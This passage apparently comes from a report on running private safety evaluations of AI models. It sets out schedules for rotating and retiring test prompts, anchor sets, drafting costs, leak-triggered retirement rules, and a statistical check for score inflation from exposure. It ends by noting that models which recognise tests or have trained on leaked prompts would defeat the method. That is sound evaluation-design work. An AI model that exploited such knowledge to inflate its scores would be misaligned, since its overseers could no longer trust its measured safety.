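After each release decision, the evaluator moves the 1,000 reserve prompts it has just used into the rotating set, where they replace the oldest half. The new prompts stay there for six months, so each is used once in a release decision and six times in monthly tests. A batch has an 87% chance of staying private through all seven uses.

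The anchors are harder than the other prompts, so that current models pass about 70% of them. The evaluator uses each anchor six times over three years and tells the developer only the overall result. It also runs several open-weight reference models on every new batch, using its own machines. It reports results on the anchors separately from results on newer prompts. *FutureBench* (2026), a test of how models handle conflicting evidence about recent events, likewise recommends separating a fixed group of questions from a new one, because replacing questions changes both their difficulty and the period they cover.

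Developers need to see examples of failures in order to fix them, so the evaluator orders 100 extra prompts for each release and never counts them in the score. The evaluator shows the developer the prompts the model fails and adds them to the regression set, along with retired prompts that once exposed a failure. The regression set grows over time, and its results don't count toward any other score.

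The evaluator needs 4,400 prompts a year for releases and 100 for anchors. Pairing each with a harmless prompt brings the total to 9,000, or 18,000 drafts if half fail review. At $50 a draft, this would cost $900,000 a year. If a language model wrote the drafts and an expert earning $100 an hour spent three minutes checking each one, the checking would cost $90,000. The evaluator would probably use experts for the most dangerous categories and a model for the rest. It also needs 1,000 spare prompts for emergencies.

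Besides the schedule, the evaluator needs rules for retiring prompts early. Like MLCommons, it can use measurements to trigger replacement, but it should also act on direct evidence of a leak:

- If a prompt appears on a public page, or someone sends it to the developer, the evaluator retires it that day, along with every prompt from the same template.
- If a prompt writer turns out to have worked for the developer, it retires all of that writer's prompts.
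- If the developer changes its terms to allow logging, it treats every later use as riskier and lowers the number of permitted uses.
- If fewer than 20 prompts in the rotating set give different verdicts for two successive models, it orders harder ones. With 20 such prompts, one model has to win at least 15 for the difference to be significant.
- If a batch in the reserve is more than a year old, it checks for outdated requests before using it.

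At each release, the evaluator also checks for hidden exposure by comparing the new model's score on the reserve with its score on the half of the rotating set that is due to stay, using a reference model to correct for difficulty. That half is three months old, so the expected gap is 1.5 points. If the gap exceeds 4 points, the evaluator replaces that half too, using the spare prompts. For models that fail on about 5% of prompts, chance would cause a false alarm less than 4% of the time. However, such a model can gain at most 5 points from exposure, so this check would catch only a nearly complete leak.

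The evaluator can detect smaller effects by combining results. Once a year, it averages the four gaps between the reserve and the outgoing half of the rotating set. Each outgoing half is six months old, so dividing the average by six gives a new estimate of β, with a standard error of about 0.1. If β were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the formula would recommend nearly nine months, and the evaluator could keep prompts longer.

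### What would make the policy wrong

The policy depends most on what the developer learns from each test. If the evaluator sent transcripts of every failure, the bias would jump as soon as the developer repaired those failures, instead of growing by half a point a month. The evaluator would then have to retire the reported prompts immediately, rather than use them six more times, or accept that the rotating set had become a regression set.

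The leak risk could also be much higher than 2%. At 10% per evaluation, a batch would have only a 48% chance of staying private through seven uses, and keeping that chance at 87% or higher would mean retiring prompts after a single use. If the evaluator instead ran everything inside an enclave and reported only pass or fail, β might be as low as 0.02. The formula would then recommend a replacement interval of more than three years, and most of the money spent on new prompts would be better spent on harder prompts or more human grading.

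A developer that released ten models a year, as Google DeepMind has, would need 11,000 prompts for release decisions alone. The evaluator might then have to use each batch for two releases or reserve unused prompts for major models.

Leaked anchors would distort the trend, and comparing against the reference models would reveal this only if those models had never trained on the anchors. New prompts won't correct inflated scores if the developer's models recognise tests or have trained on prompts from the evaluator's generator. In either case, the measured β would be close to zero, and the formula would give a replacement interval of years.
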